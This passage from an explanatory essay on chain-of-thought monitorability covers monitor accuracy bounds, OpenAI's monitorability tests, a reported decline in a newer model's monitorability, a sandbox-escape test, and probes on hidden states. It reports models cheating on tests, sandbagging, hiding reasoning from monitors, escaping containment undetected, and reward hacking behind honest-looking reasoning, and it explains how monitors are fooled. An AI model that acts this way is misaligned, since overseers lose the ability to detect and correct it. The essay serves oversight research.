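A coding agent might explain in its reasoning which library it will use and how it will name its functions. This reveals a lot about the program but may reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. In that case, the left side is large and the first term on the right is zero.

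Even when the reasoning contains the information, a real monitor may not extract it. The paper proves that the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2(G + E)), where G is the information gap and E is the elicitation error. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the agent's output from the agent's reasoning. For example, if an agent writes "use the short version again", a monitor can't predict the program without the information that the short version contains the expected test results. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges an output even when given that output. A second monitor might predict the exact program but fail to classify stored test results as cheating.

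Hidden computation adds to the information gap because the monitor has to guess what the model works out between its last written step and its output. But according to the paper, elicitation error is probably the larger problem for current models. In known failures, monitors accepted a misleading justification or obeyed instructions planted in the text they were reading. A more capable monitor, or one with more time to think, should make fewer of these errors.

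Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap, because the monitor's predictions match the agent's behaviour. The paper uses this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, the best monitor for a model trained to write coded reasoning was the model itself. The drawback is that a model that hides something as an agent may also hide it as a monitor.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

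To measure all this in practice, one needs runs where the correct verdict is known. OpenAI's test suite comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and gets its verdicts in three ways:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to detect the influence. It is told that the hint was present even when it wasn't, so that its instructions don't give the answer away.
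- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find a valid method in its reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests use outputs with a property that researchers can check. If a coding task is impossible and the program still passes its tests, the model must have cheated.

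The score, called g-mean², is the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate (the share of good runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone). A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues chose this score because, unlike the more familiar F1 score, it doesn't depend on how common bad behaviour is. A monitor that is right about 99% of bad runs and 99% of good ones always has a g-mean² of 0.98, but if only 1% of runs are bad, half its alarms are false and its F1 score is 0.66.

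For a simple yes-or-no property, a monitor's score can't exceed ((1 + d)/2)², where d is the detection limit. This maximum is 0.64 when d is 0.6, so if a monitor scores 0.64, d must be at least 0.6.

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and varied what it could see. It did much better with only the chain of thought than with only actions and final answers, and it usually did best with access to everything. Scores also tended to rise with the length of the reasoning. A developer could therefore replace a model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability and better monitorability by using more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them also helped.

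These scores need careful statistics. In one test, a model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose late in its training, but the scores made this behaviour look harder to monitor. The researchers had kept every question on which the hint seemed to increase the bad behaviour, and about half of all questions pass that filter by chance when the hint has no real effect. The monitor was therefore scored as missing behaviour that hadn't occurred. In 2026, Guan and colleagues corrected this by using some samples to select the questions and others to compute the score. Too few questions passed the new filter late in training to report any score, and the apparent decline disappeared.

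### GPT-6 Astra's decline

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies an expanded version of this suite to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also serves as the monitor. When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on Sol. It did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths when it saw everything or only the chain of thought, though in the chain-of-thought case the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.

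OpenAI attributes most of the decline to short reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing before acting, and it often left out or softened the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others. One of those two tests whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it.

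Comparing reasoning of equal length helps explain the decline, but it can also make the decline look smaller than it is for users. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower on almost every test. People overseeing a deployed model should therefore look at the score for the setting they use.

The better score for actions alone is also only partly good news. On two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint or opinion more often, which is a real improvement. On another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them more clumsily. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

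Astra can also control its reasoning far better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking when told to. OpenAI gave the models problems with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra's followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had written that controllability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

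In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor reading that text would have learned nothing about how Astra reached its answer. But the question only required recalling a fact, so the example doesn't show that Astra can hide a long argument this way.

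### Whether hard tasks still force reasoning into text

The main argument for relying on written reasoning is that models can't do hard tasks without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to. A model may lose the tendency, for instance if training rewards short reasoning, but the need comes from the architecture, which limits how many steps a standard transformer can take in sequence without writing anything. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning, in which case some of the planning has to appear in the text.

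*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports that Emmons and colleagues (2025) found reasoning easier to monitor on tasks that require it. In its tests of Astra, OpenAI likewise found no evidence that the model can hide reasoning that a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. The tests asked Astra to evade the monitor, so its failure is more informative than good behaviour in ordinary use would be. However, a better prompt might have produced a different result.

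If a task requires reasoning, the reasoning must contain information about the output, so I(O; Z | X) is above zero. However, that information may not concern the property the monitor is meant to detect, as in the example of the coding agent. Korbak and colleagues accept this, and also that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

The set of tasks that need written reasoning also shrinks as no-CoT horizons grow. An AI agent also writes commands, which go back in at the bottom layer like any sampled token, so it could complete a long task as a chain of short hidden computations linked by its actions. A monitor would still see the actions but would have to infer the plan from them, which OpenAI notes is hard for subtle misbehaviour. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose.

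### Whether the protection is weakening, and whether training can restore it

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than expected.

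One cause is better text prediction, which OpenAI had linked to the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. Another cause is cost. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to deliberately train models for hidden computation because they have practical incentives.

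The people who disagree about Astra mostly share these concerns. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said Astra's ability to solve hard mathematics problems without visible work was extremely concerning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Both had signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

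The best reply to the pessimists is that developers can train for monitorability. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tested this on mathematics problems with a deliberate flaw, which was that any negative answer earned full marks. A 7-billion-parameter model that was also rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then exploit the flaw. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's own output more predictable:

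log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output over 16 reasoning attempts at the same prompt).

The reward gives no credit for reasoning that would fit any answer, even if that reasoning looks honest. With this reward, the model exploited the flaw less and its reasoning was more transparent. The reward needs neither labels nor a monitor, so training does not encourage the model to fool one.

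In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used a similar reward after ordinary training. The reward made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had previously degraded. In models they hadn't degraded, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

This is encouraging, but the training restores the model's tendency to write things down, not its need to. A model trained this way could presumably still solve the same problems without text if it had a reason to. The researchers had also caused the damage themselves in known ways, so it is unclear whether the method would reverse a decline like Astra's, whose causes OpenAI is still investigating.

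### What models can do unseen and what they do

Most of the alarming results come from tests in which researchers either tell a model to evade its monitor or prevent it from reasoning in text. These tests measure ability, but an overseer also needs to know how often models use that ability.

In AISI's sandbox test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex operations. AISI gave no data on how often models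 control their written reasoning in ordinary use.

OpenAI has estimated Astra's behaviour as well as its ability. It reran the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

The same system card gives a reason for caution, because a monitor that misses more of what Astra does will also raise fewer flags. But missed cases would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's (34/73 = 0.47). That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data or disabling a monitoring system, because they are visible in the actions, where Astra scored better than Sol. The comparison is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake.

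The estimate is less certain when models know they are being tested. In the same runs, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These figures also come from reading text, so they miss any awareness the models don't write down. Apollo Research tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage and found such awareness in up to half its samples. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

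### Reading hidden states instead

If a model's text becomes less informative, overseers with access to its internals can monitor its hidden states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tests how well this works for models that reason in text and models that reason in vectors.

Ferreira and colleagues used versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered immediately, reasoned in text, or took latent steps by one of two methods. Some prompts included a hint that gave the correct answer, such as a remark about what the user thought the answer was. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They chose correct hints because the answer alone would reveal that a model had followed a false one. Without a hint, a model rarely gives the particular wrong answer that a false hint would suggest.

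Some of the original models didn't rely on the hint, so the researchers trained them all to use it. They then compared monitors that read the text, monitors that read a translation of the latent steps into words, and a probe on the hidden states at the answer.

The probe was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of reasoning. On mathematics problems, monitors that read written reasoning could match it, because the written steps often led to a different number from the one the model gave. On common-sense questions, many arguments can support the same answer, so there was less mismatch between reasoning and answer to find. Translating the latent steps into words closed the gap with written reasoning on mathematics but not on common-sense questions. The task and the monitor's access to hidden states mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text or in vectors.

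This result weakens the claim that a model can't be monitored once it stops reasoning in text. But the models were very small, and the researchers had taught them the behaviour that the monitors were looking for. The probe had also learned from labelled examples of that behaviour. Monitoring became less reliable on common-sense questions from a different dataset.

If the text monitor already has the full prompt, a probe can't increase d, but it can save a lot of computation. For example, anyone with the model's weights could tell whether a hint changed an answer by running the model again without the hint, instead of using a probe.

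Results for deception are less consistent. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several studies in which probes matched or outperformed text monitors. It also cites one in which access to internals gave an AI agent no advantage in auditing other models, and another in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal. *AgentDecept* (2026) notes that deception detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie, and that critics warn against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

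A good test score also doesn't guarantee that a detector will work well as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to a detector that scored 0.998 out of 1 but didn't necessarily identify malicious content. Probes can also become outdated when the developer updates the model.

Probes can also raise mostly false alarms when harmful interactions are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 interactions is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones with a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million interactions, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Developers can therefore use probes, which need little compute, as a first filter and send only the flagged interactions to a monitor that needs more. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes this approach. In this example, the second monitor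 would read about 10,000 interactions instead of a million.

If the second monitor reads only text, it has the same limit on detection. It may dismiss a correct alarm when the hidden states contain evidence that it can't find in the text. The paper on cyber misuse treats a model that deliberately tries to evade its monitor as a separate problem, which its tests of misuse by human users don't address.
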